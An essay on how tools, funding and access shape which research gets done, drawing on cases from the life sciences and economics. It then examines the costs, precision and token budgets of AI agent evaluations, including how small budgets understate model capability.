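Clarke and Fujimura (1992), in *The Right tools for the job*, question the idea that a tool is good or bad in itself. Their edited volume covers research materials and methods in the twentieth-century life sciences, including flatworms, maize, taxidermy and a pressure gauge used in metabolic studies. The contributors examine how researchers make a tool "right" for a job, keep it right, and sometimes lose that fit and have to rebuild it. Scientists can adjust the tool, the job, or the standard by which they judge success.

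The Pap smear is a clear example. A clinician scrapes cells from the cervix onto a glass slide, and a technician searches them under a microscope for signs of cancer. *Making the Pap Smear into the 'Right Tool' for the Job* (Casper and Clarke, 1998) traces how the test became the world's most widely used cancer-screening technology despite serious faults. George Papanicolaou first presented it as a cancer test in 1928, but pathologists, who were used to examining solid tissue, received it poorly.

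The smear's prospects changed in 1945, when the American Cancer Society took it up. New leaders skilled at fundraising had just reorganised the charity, and its annual budget had risen from $102,000 in 1943 to more than $4 million. They wanted cancer detection in every doctor's office, and the smear needed no elaborate equipment. Pathologists who hoped for a share of the money began to support the test too. It became the right tool largely because a wealthy sponsor chose a job that suited it.

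Making the test work took decades. Experts repeatedly revised the categories for abnormal cells, and many laboratories settled for local agreement on how to use them. A slide holds between 50,000 and 300,000 cells, and one expert estimated that a careful reading takes at least five minutes. Laboratories kept costs down by giving most of the reading to poorly paid technicians, nearly all women. At some low-cost laboratories, technicians often read 200 or more slides a day, which would take nearly 17 hours at five minutes each. Women's health groups pressed for tighter regulation.

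A laboratory that reads slides too fast produces an understatement in the sense used for AI evaluations, because it runs the right test with too little labour and finds too little disease. Casper and Clarke cite estimates that even in ordinary practice the smear fails to detect between 15% and 40% of cancers and precancerous conditions, or as many as half. Yet US deaths from cervical cancer fell by about 70% between 1947 and 1984, and medical researchers credit the test with a significant part of the decline. A flawed test can be well worth using, provided the people who rely on a negative result know how often it is wrong.

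Whether the test was the right tool also depended on who was judging. Pathologists expected about three-quarters of the slides to be normal and dreaded the workload, while the charity saw a cheap way to reach millions of women. Casper and Clarke judge the test mainly from the position of the women who depend on it.

### Undone science

The Cancer Society concentrated on finding and treating cancer rather than preventing it. A sociologist can ask how Papanicolaou's supporters won its backing, but also why those who preferred prevention did not. In *Undone Science* (2010), Scott Frickel, David Hess and colleagues take up the second kind of question, using the term "undone science" for research that institutions leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored, but that social movements or other civic groups often consider worthwhile. They attribute these gaps to struggles over research agendas, in which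 governments and companies usually have more influence than the people who want the research.

Fujimura asks how scientists make their projects succeed, while Frickel, Hess and colleagues ask why nobody has answered a question that some people want answered. Both accounts involve sponsors, who belong to Fujimura's third level. But Fujimura treats a sponsor's refusal mainly as an obstacle for the researcher to work around, while a study of undone science would try to explain why the sponsor refused.

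Doable problems can still go undone. Several AI developers, for example, once did detailed environmental reporting and then cut back. Other problems may be hard to study today partly because earlier sponsors chose not to pay for the tools.

Research can lose out without anyone suppressing it. Rushforth, Franssen and de Rijcke (2018), in *Portfolios of Worth*, studied two research groups at a Dutch medical centre. The centre's managers publicly complained that biomedical scientists were chasing citations and prestigious journals instead of helping patients. They had started to change the criteria for promotion, but the changes were too new and too small to benefit either group, and grants and reputations still depended largely on publication. Hackett, Parker and colleagues (2017), in *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work*, argue more generally that the social purposes built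 into scientific organisations affect both what research gets done and "what remains undone".

The concept also has a weakness, because the amount of research nobody has done is unlimited and a gap is interesting only when somebody can say why the research is needed. A campaign group's demand is evidence that people want an answer, but it does not prove that a study could provide one or that the answer would be worth the cost.

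### Applying the three levels to AI evaluation

Fujimura studied cancer laboratories, not AI evaluators. The comparison below applies the three levels to two hypothetical AI evaluations as an illustration, not as evidence of how anyone chose between them. One is a coding test in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an AI agent can run programs without affecting other systems. The other is a year-long study of whether people become dependent on chatbots.

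| Level | Coding test in a sandbox | Year-long study of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | The agent repairs faulty code, and a program marks the result. | Researchers define dependence, measure it repeatedly and find a suitable comparison group. |
| Laboratory | A few engineers need computing power and access to the model. | Staff recruit participants, obtain ethical approval, protect personal data and keep people from dropping out. |
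| Social world | Developers and buyers already know how to use such scores. | Funders wait more than a year, and developers may have to share records of use. |

The coding test looks simple partly because other people have done much of the articulation. A team that builds on SWE-bench inherits its bug reports, repairs and reviews. The team could still fail at the third level if a developer refused to let it test an unreleased model.

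The dependence study has problems at every level, and money would solve only some of them. A large grant could pay for recruitment and salaries, but the researchers would still need a way to distinguish dependence from frequent but harmless use, and the company could still refuse to release its records. The company might also replace the chatbot halfway through the year, and the results would then describe a product that no longer exists.

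A team in this position might make the study doable by changing it. It could survey users once about their habits, or have a language model play a lonely user for an afternoon. Either would be a substitution, since neither follows real people for long enough to see dependence develop. The team could instead keep the original design but recruit too few people, and so miss a real effect. If it gave up, the result would be an omission. Fujimura's account helps explain all three outcomes, but it does not predict which one the team would choose.

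### Explanation or hindsight

If every completed project counts as doable and every abandoned one as not doable, calling a project doable only redescribes what happened, which casts doubt on the whole idea.

As a partial answer, Fujimura and colleagues propose following a single project while it is under way and recording each interruption, solution and change in the question. An observer can then note that a laboratory lacks a skill or a sponsor before anyone knows whether the project will survive. The three conditions in the 1988 paper can also be checked in advance. For example, Bishop's review offered other scientists problems that matched techniques and laboratories they already had.

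Rushforth and colleagues add that, over time, a research group accumulates materials, techniques and ideas that suit one another, and that these narrow the range of problems its members are likely to consider doable. If that is right, two groups with similar interests but different equipment should tend to choose different problems, and evidence that they choose the same ones would count against the claim.

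Fujimura's evidence cannot settle the matter. One scientist said oncogene research was surging because "the work is doable", but people who have already joined a bandwagon may give whatever reason now seems sensible. The 1988 paper does not systematically compare the problems scientists took up with those they considered and dropped. Fujimura, Star and Gerson warn that researchers need to compare cases, rather than describe a single one, to learn when a concept applies and to avoid simply adopting the participants' view.

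A rival explanation is that scientists chose oncogenes because the theory was promising. Almost everyone Fujimura interviewed was excited about the questions that molecular biology allowed them to ask, and Bishop later shared a Nobel Prize for work on the origin of oncogenes. Fujimura counts intellectual excitement among the reasons for joining but does not try to work out how much it mattered. Because the problem was both convenient and exciting, we cannot tell from this history which quality attracted more people. A better test would be to study what happens when a tool becomes cheaper or easier to get for reasons unrelated to the promise of the research, as some quantitative studies have tried to do.

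Scientists do not always choose the quickest option. The leaders of the two Dutch groups kept what Rushforth and colleagues call a portfolio, combining fundamental and clinical problems so that they could benefit if funders began rewarding different work. Established leaders can do this more easily than a new researcher who needs results for the next grant application. Doability may therefore explain the choices of junior or poorly funded researchers better than those of senior ones.

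### Who builds the missing tools

Another objection is that scientists build the tools they lack when they care enough about a problem. The history of cancer research supports this. Papanicolaou developed a new way of staining cells to make the smear more useful. Molecular biologists lacked the tools to study oncogenes in 1970, but they invented the techniques they needed and were studying these genes in 1980.

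Fujimura could accept all of this, because the theory says that scientists construct doable problems rather than find them ready-made. Fujimura and colleagues also argue that interruptions produce new organisations. When reproductive biologists had to suspend experiments for lack of a regular supply of fresh ovaries, companies that sold biological materials expanded to meet the demand. New biotechnology firms later supplied materials for oncogene research because scientists did not want to stop their experiments to make the materials themselves.

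If people can build a missing tool, the important question is who will pay for it. Fujimura reports that commercial suppliers could invest in oncogene materials only after the techniques were standard, because they could not have made a profit from expensive, state-of-the-art methods. The founder of one such firm, Oncor, was betting on a future market for diagnosing tumours, but its immediate customers were basic researchers. Firms had a reason to serve a field with hundreds of funded laboratories. A question that interests only a few poorly funded groups offers no such market, so the tools for studying it will probably not be built unless a government, charity or company pays for them.

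Even popular tools can take years to develop and gain acceptance. The 1982 recipe manual came nine years after scientists joined DNA from simple and complex organisms. Papanicolaou first presented the Pap smear 20 years before the 1948 conference that marked a turning point in its acceptance. Scientists could return to their questions once the tools were ready, but a regulator who has to rule on an AI model this year cannot wait that long.

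## Whether new tools change what is studied: evidence from other sciences

Case studies like Fujimura's cannot separate the effect of a tool from the interests of the scientists who adopt it. Economists try to do so by finding a sudden change in a tool's price or availability that had nothing to do with those interests, which they call a natural experiment. Comparing research before and after the change is not enough, because funding and fashions change too. They also need a comparison group that faced the same funding and fashions but did not get the tool:

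effect = change among those who got the tool − change among those who did not

This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed equally without the tool. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years.

### Cheaper equipment and cheaper data

In November 2010, Microsoft launched the Kinect, a $150 motion sensor for playing video games without a handheld controller. Within days, a Spanish student had written software that let ordinary computers read its data. Until then, engineers working on motion sensing had used 3D cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000 and had written much of the image-processing code themselves. Microsoft had designed the Kinect for games and at first opposed efforts to hack it, so its arrival in laboratories had little to do with the state of the research.

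*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) matched researchers in motion sensing with others who had published at a similar rate, on a similar range of topics and with as many co-authors. Those who already worked on motion sensing went from 1.18 papers a year before the launch to 1.25 afterwards, while their comparison group fell from 1.21 to 1.15. The increase relative to the comparison group was about 0.13 papers a year, and 9% in a fuller statistical model. The motion-sensing researchers also covered about 5% more topics.

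The increases were much larger for newcomers, who first published on motion sensing after the launch. They produced 65% more papers than their comparison group and covered 43% more topics. These figures probably overstate the Kinect's effect, because the study defines newcomers by what they published after the launch. Anyone who happened to have a few productive years then had more chances to publish on motion sensing and so count as a newcomer. The 9% figure avoids this problem because those researchers had entered the field before the launch.

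The study also can't fully separate the effect of the Kinect's low price from the effects of its publicity and the coding it saved researchers. Furman and Teodoridis think the saved coding mattered most, since rich institutions gained as well as poorer ones.

A change in the price of satellite images had similar results. From 1985, a private operator ran NASA's Landsat programme, charged $4,400 per image and prohibited sharing. When the programme returned to the US government in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images freely. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across and compared blocks that already had many clear images in 1985 with blocks that had few because of clouds or technical faults. The new terms should have helped research on the first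 group more, because scientists had more images of those blocks to buy and share.

Publications on the well-covered blocks tripled relative to those on the others. Landsat research also grew faster than a sample of over 50,000 other papers in the earth and environmental sciences, so general growth in environmental research does not seem to explain the increase. Nagaraj and colleagues found that scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited disproportionately. New users tended to study neglected regions near their homes and to introduce new topics.

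Research increased most in blocks that already had clear images, since a lower price could not supply images that nobody had managed to take.

### Permission and distance

Licence terms, as well as money, can be a barrier to using new tools. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of genetically engineering mice, called Cre-lox and Onco. Its licence required scientists to report their progress every year, limited how they could share mice and entitled DuPont to revenue from any commercial product. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that removed these conditions for academics. Scientists could already get most knock-out mice, which were made by a third method, without such restrictions, so knock-out mice served as the main comparison group for measuring the agreements' effects.

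*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) counted citations to the papers that introduced 130 of the affected mice and 2,041 others, assuming that scientists who use a mouse cite its paper. Allowing two years for new research to appear, it found that the agreements raised citations to the affected mice by 30%. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that. Citations by scientists who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while those by existing users rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. The number of new keywords in the citing papers rose by 26%, which suggests that scientists were also using the mice to study new questions.

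The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) offers an explanation. A laboratory that already has a mouse and gets good results from it can keep working in the same narrow area, but one with an untested idea is less willing to pay a high initial cost for an experiment that may lead nowhere.

The effect also depended on the type of restriction. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and after the agreement their citations in basic science journals rose by 120%, with no change in applied journals. Onco mice had been available from a non-profit repository, but anyone who developed a product with them faced DuPont's claims. Their citations rose by 57% in applied journals and did not change significantly in basic ones.

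These separate estimates are fragile because the sample included only 28 Cre-lox mice. The agreements were also a response to scientists' complaints, so the choice of mice was not random, although the timing seems to have surprised most researchers. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) report that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which was a possible drawback.

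Distance can also restrict research. Economists who want to use confidential US census records on people and firms have generally had to work in a secure facility. Between 1994 and 2019, the Census Bureau and its partners built a network of 31 such facilities. In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) compared economists whose institutions gained a facility with similar economists elsewhere. A local facility raised use of the data by 116% to 118% of the average level, and publications in top-ranked journals by about 18%. Some economists who never used the data also moved towards related topics and methods after learning of colleagues' results.

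Institutions that host a centre may differ from others in ways that also affect research. To check whether such differences explained their results, Nagaraj and Tranchero also compared economists who could use the data with colleagues at the same institution who worked on theory or used other data. This comparison gave similar results.

The economist Robert Solow worried that large datasets would lead economists away from important puzzles and towards marginal questions. Nagaraj and Tranchero respond that the economists they studied published in better journals and were cited more often in policy documents. This is good evidence that the new research was useful, but it doesn't show which questions those economists gave up.

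The benefits also spread less widely than those of cheaper satellite images. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) reports that confidential census data is still used mostly by established researchers at prestigious institutions. One likely reason is that scientists can send each other satellite images, but they need approval and often have to travel to use census data in a secure facility.

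### The streetlight effect

Solow's worry resembles an old joke, retold in The New Republic, about a drunk man who looks for his wallet under a streetlight, although he dropped it somewhere else, because the light is better there. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan called this "the principle of the drunkard's search" in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964). Researchers now usually call it the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data or tools make it easy rather than where the answer is most likely to be. *Streetlight Effects* (Khurana, 2023) classifies it as a psychological bias.

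*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that even sensible people can end up searching only where the light is, as the drunk man foolishly does. In one of the paper's numerical examples, five people choose among five projects in each of two rounds. Each project is worth 0, 6 or 15 points, with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%, so an untried project is worth 3.6 points on average. Everyone learns the results after the first round, and any number of people can choose the same project and each receive its full value.

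If nobody knows anything beforehand, all the projects look equally good, so the five people spread out and try every one. They average 3.6 points each in the first round. The chance that at least one project is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. In the second round everyone switches to the best project found, which is worth 11.0 points on average, for a total of 14.6 each.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Someone who tries an unknown project first gives up 2.4 points on average (6 − 3.6) for a 20% chance of finding a project worth 15, which would add 9 points in the second round. That chance adds only 1.8 points on average, so everyone takes the known project and nobody finds one worth 15. Yet all five people would benefit from a discovery, so one person's exploration would gain the group 9 points on average (5 × 1.8), but the explorer would bear the whole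 loss and receive only a fifth of the gain.

| What everyone knows at the start | Average total per person | Chance of finding a project worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6 | 67% |
| One project is worth 0 | 13.5 | 59% |
| One project is worth 6 | 12.0 | 0% |
| One project is worth 15 | 30.0 | Already found |

Knowing about a moderate success does more harm here than knowing about a failure, because people rule out the failure and keep exploring. With the other numbers unchanged, the problem arises only when the known project is worth between about 5.5 and 7.5 points. If it is worth less, somebody has a reason to explore, and if it is worth more, the group does better by settling for it than by starting with no information. Competition also weakens the effect, because when only the first few people to choose a project can profit from it, the rest have to look elsewhere.

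Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people in an online game, in which groups of five searched mountains for gems. When players knew the location of a medium-value gem, the share of hidden mountains they explored was 38.6 percentage points lower. They were 56% less likely to find the most valuable gem in rounds that had one, and their group earned about 5% less. Some players explored anyway, so the effect was weaker than in the model. The effect disappeared when only one player could profit from each mountain.

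The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the search for genes that cause disease. In 1982, for example, a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and a gene called APOA1. The link attracted further research, and scientists did not identify the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, found only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, although the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

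Across thousands of diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only weak leads. The difference was 16 percentage points and breakthroughs were delayed by 2.8 years, according to the paper's summary, but the simplest comparison in its detailed results gives 11 points and 1.7 years.

Diseases with moderate early leads might simply be harder, so the researchers used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study if mice have a counterpart. Scientists published on such genes 2.6 years earlier on average. For some diseases, more of these genes happened to be moderate leads, and those diseases had fewer and later breakthroughs.

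One weakness is that each gene's score depends partly on how many sources support its link to the disease, so a neglected gene may score low because few people have studied it. Some diseases may also have no high-value gene to find, but the delay persisted when the researchers looked only at diseases for which scientists eventually found one.

### Why neglected genes stay neglected

Humans have more than 19,000 protein-coding genes, and most research concerns a minority of them. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014) reports that after two decades of intensive genetics research, almost nothing had been published on more than a third of all protein-coding genes.

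Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that much of the difference in how often human genes are studied can be explained without assuming that scientists chose the most important ones. They accurately predicted the number of publications on a gene using a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties, together with what scientists knew about related genes in laboratory species. The same information predicted when scientists first reported on the gene and how much government funding it attracted.

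One would expect this if scientists began with the genes that were easiest to study and others then built on their results. But an accurate prediction does not prove that convenience was the cause, since some properties that make a gene easy to study might also make it important.

Better tools have not closed the gap between well-known and neglected genes. Scientists can now measure thousands of genes in one experiment, and neglected genes often appear among the notable results. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) finds that researchers drop these genes when they summarise and write up their findings. Later studies do not pick them up either. The original shortage of tools may be over, but a well-known gene still has earlier papers to cite and colleagues who are interested in it.

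### What carries over to AI evaluation

None of these studies concerns people who evaluate AI. They suggest what to look for among evaluators, but not how large any effect would be.

The price and terms of a tool affect who works on a question and which questions they choose, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. The engineered mice are the closest parallel to outside testing of AI models, because DuPont set the conditions on which outsiders could use what they wanted to study. But DuPont was mainly protecting its revenue, while an AI developer also has a stake in what the evaluator finds.

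The Kinect, the mice and the satellite images all brought in new people and new topics, so the studies do not support the simple claim that convenient tools narrow research. A free, ready-made scaffold might likewise let doctors or lawyers test AI agents in their own fields for the first time.

If the model is right, narrowing is more likely when a moderately useful test already exists and nobody has enough reason to develop a better one. Any number of evaluators can report scores on an established coding benchmark, but a team that spends a year developing a new test, for example of whether agents lose safety instructions during long sessions, has to do all the work itself and may end up with nothing usable. Competition could offset this, since the creators of a popular benchmark get credit that later users do not.

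Evaluators also have less freedom than academics to change the subject. A geneticist who can't get a mouse can study something else, but a developer that has to assess hacking risk before a release must produce some result. If resources are short, it may use a cheaper test or run the right one too few times. Natural experiments that count papers, topics and citations would miss both problems, because a weak study of the right topic counts the same as a strong one.

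Timing is another difference. The effect of the mouse agreements was still growing four years after the first new research appeared, and by then most AI models would be obsolete.

Researchers could run a similar study on evaluators. If a developer suddenly gave outsiders deeper access to one family of models but not another, researchers could compare which risks outsiders tested in each family before and after the change. They would also have to judge the quality of the tests, since a count would not show whether evaluators had replaced a weak test with a better one.

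## Money and computing power

A laboratory that bought a Kinect could use it for years. An AI evaluator has to pay again each time a model attempts a task, because developers charge for every token, or word fragment, that the model reads or writes. The cost of a test is roughly:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × (tokens per attempt × price per token + hardware + grading)

### What tests cost

PaperBench, one of the most expensive benchmarks, asks an agent to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing and running all the code itself. A 12-hour attempt at one paper costs about $400 with OpenAI's o1 model, and grading it with a second model costs another $66 (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, *PaperBench*, 2025). One attempt at each of the 20 papers therefore costs about $9,320. The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI evaluation, puts the total at about $9,500 in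 *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

Most agent benchmarks cost less, but the bill grows quickly when evaluators compare many models. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Prices varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40.

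*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists these costs for testing one agent once:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | $0.31–$180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs 50 software faults | $4–$1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Completes 300 tasks on websites | $5–$1,610 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that require web research | $7.80–$2,829 |
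| PaperBench Code-Dev | Writes code for 20 papers without running it | About $4,200 |
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 papers in full | About $9,500 |

Prices like these have already caused gaps. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half as much as the rest of the project, so they tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. OpenAI released PaperBench Code-Dev for groups that can't afford the full benchmark. It grades the code an agent writes but doesn't check whether the code reproduces the paper's results. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one, and the correlation between the two was only 0.48. Starace and colleagues recommend the short version only as a preliminary indication. An evaluator who reported it as a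 measure of research ability would be substituting a narrower test for the full one.

A large developer can easily afford any test in the table, but many university groups cannot. Kapoor and colleagues had grants and also received free credits from OpenAI, whose models were among those they tested. The EvalEval Coalition points out that different groups often pay to run the same models on the same tasks. It argues that publishing the full record of each run could save more money than shortening the benchmarks.

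### Why agent tests are hard to shrink

Fixed sets of questions can be shortened a great deal with little loss of accuracy. HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford University, originally cost about $100,000 to run on 30 models. Later research found that 1/100 to 1/200 of the computing power would have produced nearly the same ranking. Another method cut MMLU, the exam benchmark, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Such large cuts are possible because most questions add little information. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help rank them.

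Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, applied the same idea to eight agent benchmarks. The information a task gives about agents' ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of agents that solve it. This product is 0.25 for a task that half of them solve and 0.09 for one that 90% solve. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and reduced the cost roughly two- to threefold. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports a larger saving from running a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which reduced the cost for one model from $225 to $47.

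Agent benchmarks can't be shortened as much because they have fewer tasks. A benchmark of 50 tasks, for example, can't be cut a hundredfold. Each remaining task still requires a long and expensive attempt. Results also depend on the scaffold as well as the model, so tasks that separated earlier agents may not separate new ones. Benchmarks in which the agent has to train a model are even harder to shorten, and the EvalEval Coalition knows of no general method for doing so.

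Short versions of benchmarks also preserve rankings better than scores. When Ndzomga tested the best task-selection methods on agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, they put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but predicted only 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90% in the easiest check. This is good enough for a buyer choosing between two agents, but a safety evaluator usually needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all. Ndzomga's rule discards the tasks that hardly any earlier agent could solve, which is where a new capability would first appear. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark for claims about absolute ability and after any large jump in performance.

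Other methods try to predict the result of an expensive run. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops an attempt once its outcome seems clear, and *PACE* (2026) estimates agents' scores from cheaper benchmarks. Both depend on new agents behaving enough like old ones.

### What precision costs

A score is an estimate, because a different set of tasks would give a somewhat different result. If a model passes a proportion *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a 50% success rate, it is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 2.5 with 400. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many tasks and costs four times as much. Even with 400 tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 55%.

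Running the same tasks again helps less than adding new ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of error: the choice of tasks, and the model's luck on each attempt. Repeats average out only the luck. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, and the squared standard error with *K* attempts per task is:

(1/12 + 1/(6*K*)) / *n*

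| Design | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one attempt each | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 400 tasks, one attempt each | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 100 tasks, eight attempts each | 800 | 3.2 points |
| 800 tasks, one attempt each | 800 | 1.8 points |

Repeating the same 100 tasks, however many times, would never bring the error below 2.9 points. The true error can also be larger than the simple formula gives if tasks resemble one another. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error of one reading test three times as large. SWE-bench may have a similar problem, since all its tasks come from 12 projects.

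Repeats are still useful, partly because new tasks can be expensive to write. Each PaperBench marking scheme, for example, took several weeks. Repeats also show how consistent an agent is. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent succeeded in 60% of single attempts but passed all eight attempts on only 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have passed all eight on less than 2% of them (0.6^8), so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

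Running each evaluation eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to $320,000, and the cost of one PaperBench evaluation from $9,500 to $76,000. By April 2026, the leaderboard's team had paused testing new models to work on reliability. But lack of money doesn't explain all the imprecision in published results. Error bars cost almost nothing to calculate, yet *evalci* (2026) notes that most of the evaluation literature omits them.

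### How token budgets affect scores

Evaluators can also save money by stopping each attempt early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how this affects scores by giving six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

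All six models used the same simple scaffold, which summarised the earlier part of long attempts. Each model made ten attempts at every task. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In five of the attempts, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was right or, on the medical benchmark, its score. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

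The researchers added results from two of AISI's hacking tests, which had used similar methods and five attempts per task. One consists of 71 short challenges and has results for ten models. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network and has results for five. Across all seven benchmarks, the study covers 12 models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
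|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
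| AISI hacking challenges | 71 | Not compared | 50 million | All ten models still improving |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | 1 | Not compared | 100 million | Three of five models still improving |

The gains in software are small partly because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the range of budgets that evaluators usually use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

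On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a larger budget would not have raised them, at least with this scaffold.

Some of the other results are less certain than the table suggests. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, and its gains varied widely between models. The researchers counted a model as "still improving" if its score was rising by as little as one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. They also gave credit if any submitted answer was correct. This suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack has worked, better than medical questions, where a patient can't tell which of several answers to trust. When they counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

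Scores also depend on how the model uses its tokens. When the largest budget was split into ten shorter attempts and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, success rose by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam. It rose by only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent needs a long run to make progress. Because the study used one simple scaffold, McFadyen and colleagues regard their scores as a lower bound on what the models can do.

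A single long attempt can be inexpensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 each, five attempts at all 71 challenges would cost $3,550 per model. In the same research, models solved about 8% of tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success increased by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain cost twice as much as the last.

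### Why newer models lose more from a small budget

Older models often get stuck early, and extra tokens then make little difference. Newer models are more likely to detect a mistake, try another approach and keep making progress until the evaluator stops them. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models levelled off first, while most of the later ones kept improving with larger token budgets.

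Long tasks also need more tokens. In hacking and software tests, AISI found that a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If the limit is enough for tasks that take a person two hours, it doesn't affect the score of a model that can manage only 30-minute tasks, but it makes a model that could do ten-hour tasks look much less capable than it is.

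AISI estimated how the token budget affects models' time horizons on its hacking challenges, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the most capable models from about two hours to 14. According to The Decoder, the horizon also doubled faster with the larger budget, every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91. The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, because ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* gives the longest task in AISI's tests as 12 hours.

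ITPro also reports that AISI had kept the 2.5-million limit for reasons unrelated to money. The limit let AISI compare new results with old ones, and without it success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. A low limit can thus keep an ageing benchmark useful for longer, but it understates what the models can do.

McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget into several attempts helped newer models less than older ones, probably because newer models more often succeed in one long run. AISI adds that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. Tests with limited budgets understate ability most on long tasks where a model can check its work and recover from errors.

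### When more spending does not help

Several results seem to contradict the case for larger budgets. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower settings for how much reasoning a model does before it acts, and found no improvement from the higher setting in 21 of 36 comparisons. On the Online Mind2Web benchmark, one agent completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while another completed 42% for $171.

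The second comparison involves different models and scaffolds, so it shows that an expensive agent can be poor value, but it doesn't rule out that either agent would have done better with a larger budget. The reasoning comparison is more relevant, but for Anthropic's models the higher setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, whereas McFadyen and colleagues let whole attempts run to millions of tokens. A model that can think longer before each step may still run out of time to finish the task.

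How much extra money helps also depends on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) limited agents' spending on two kinds of security work. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of hacking challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. When the same model investigated past attacks using security logs, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The agents that did best at these investigations chose their searches carefully rather than making more of them.

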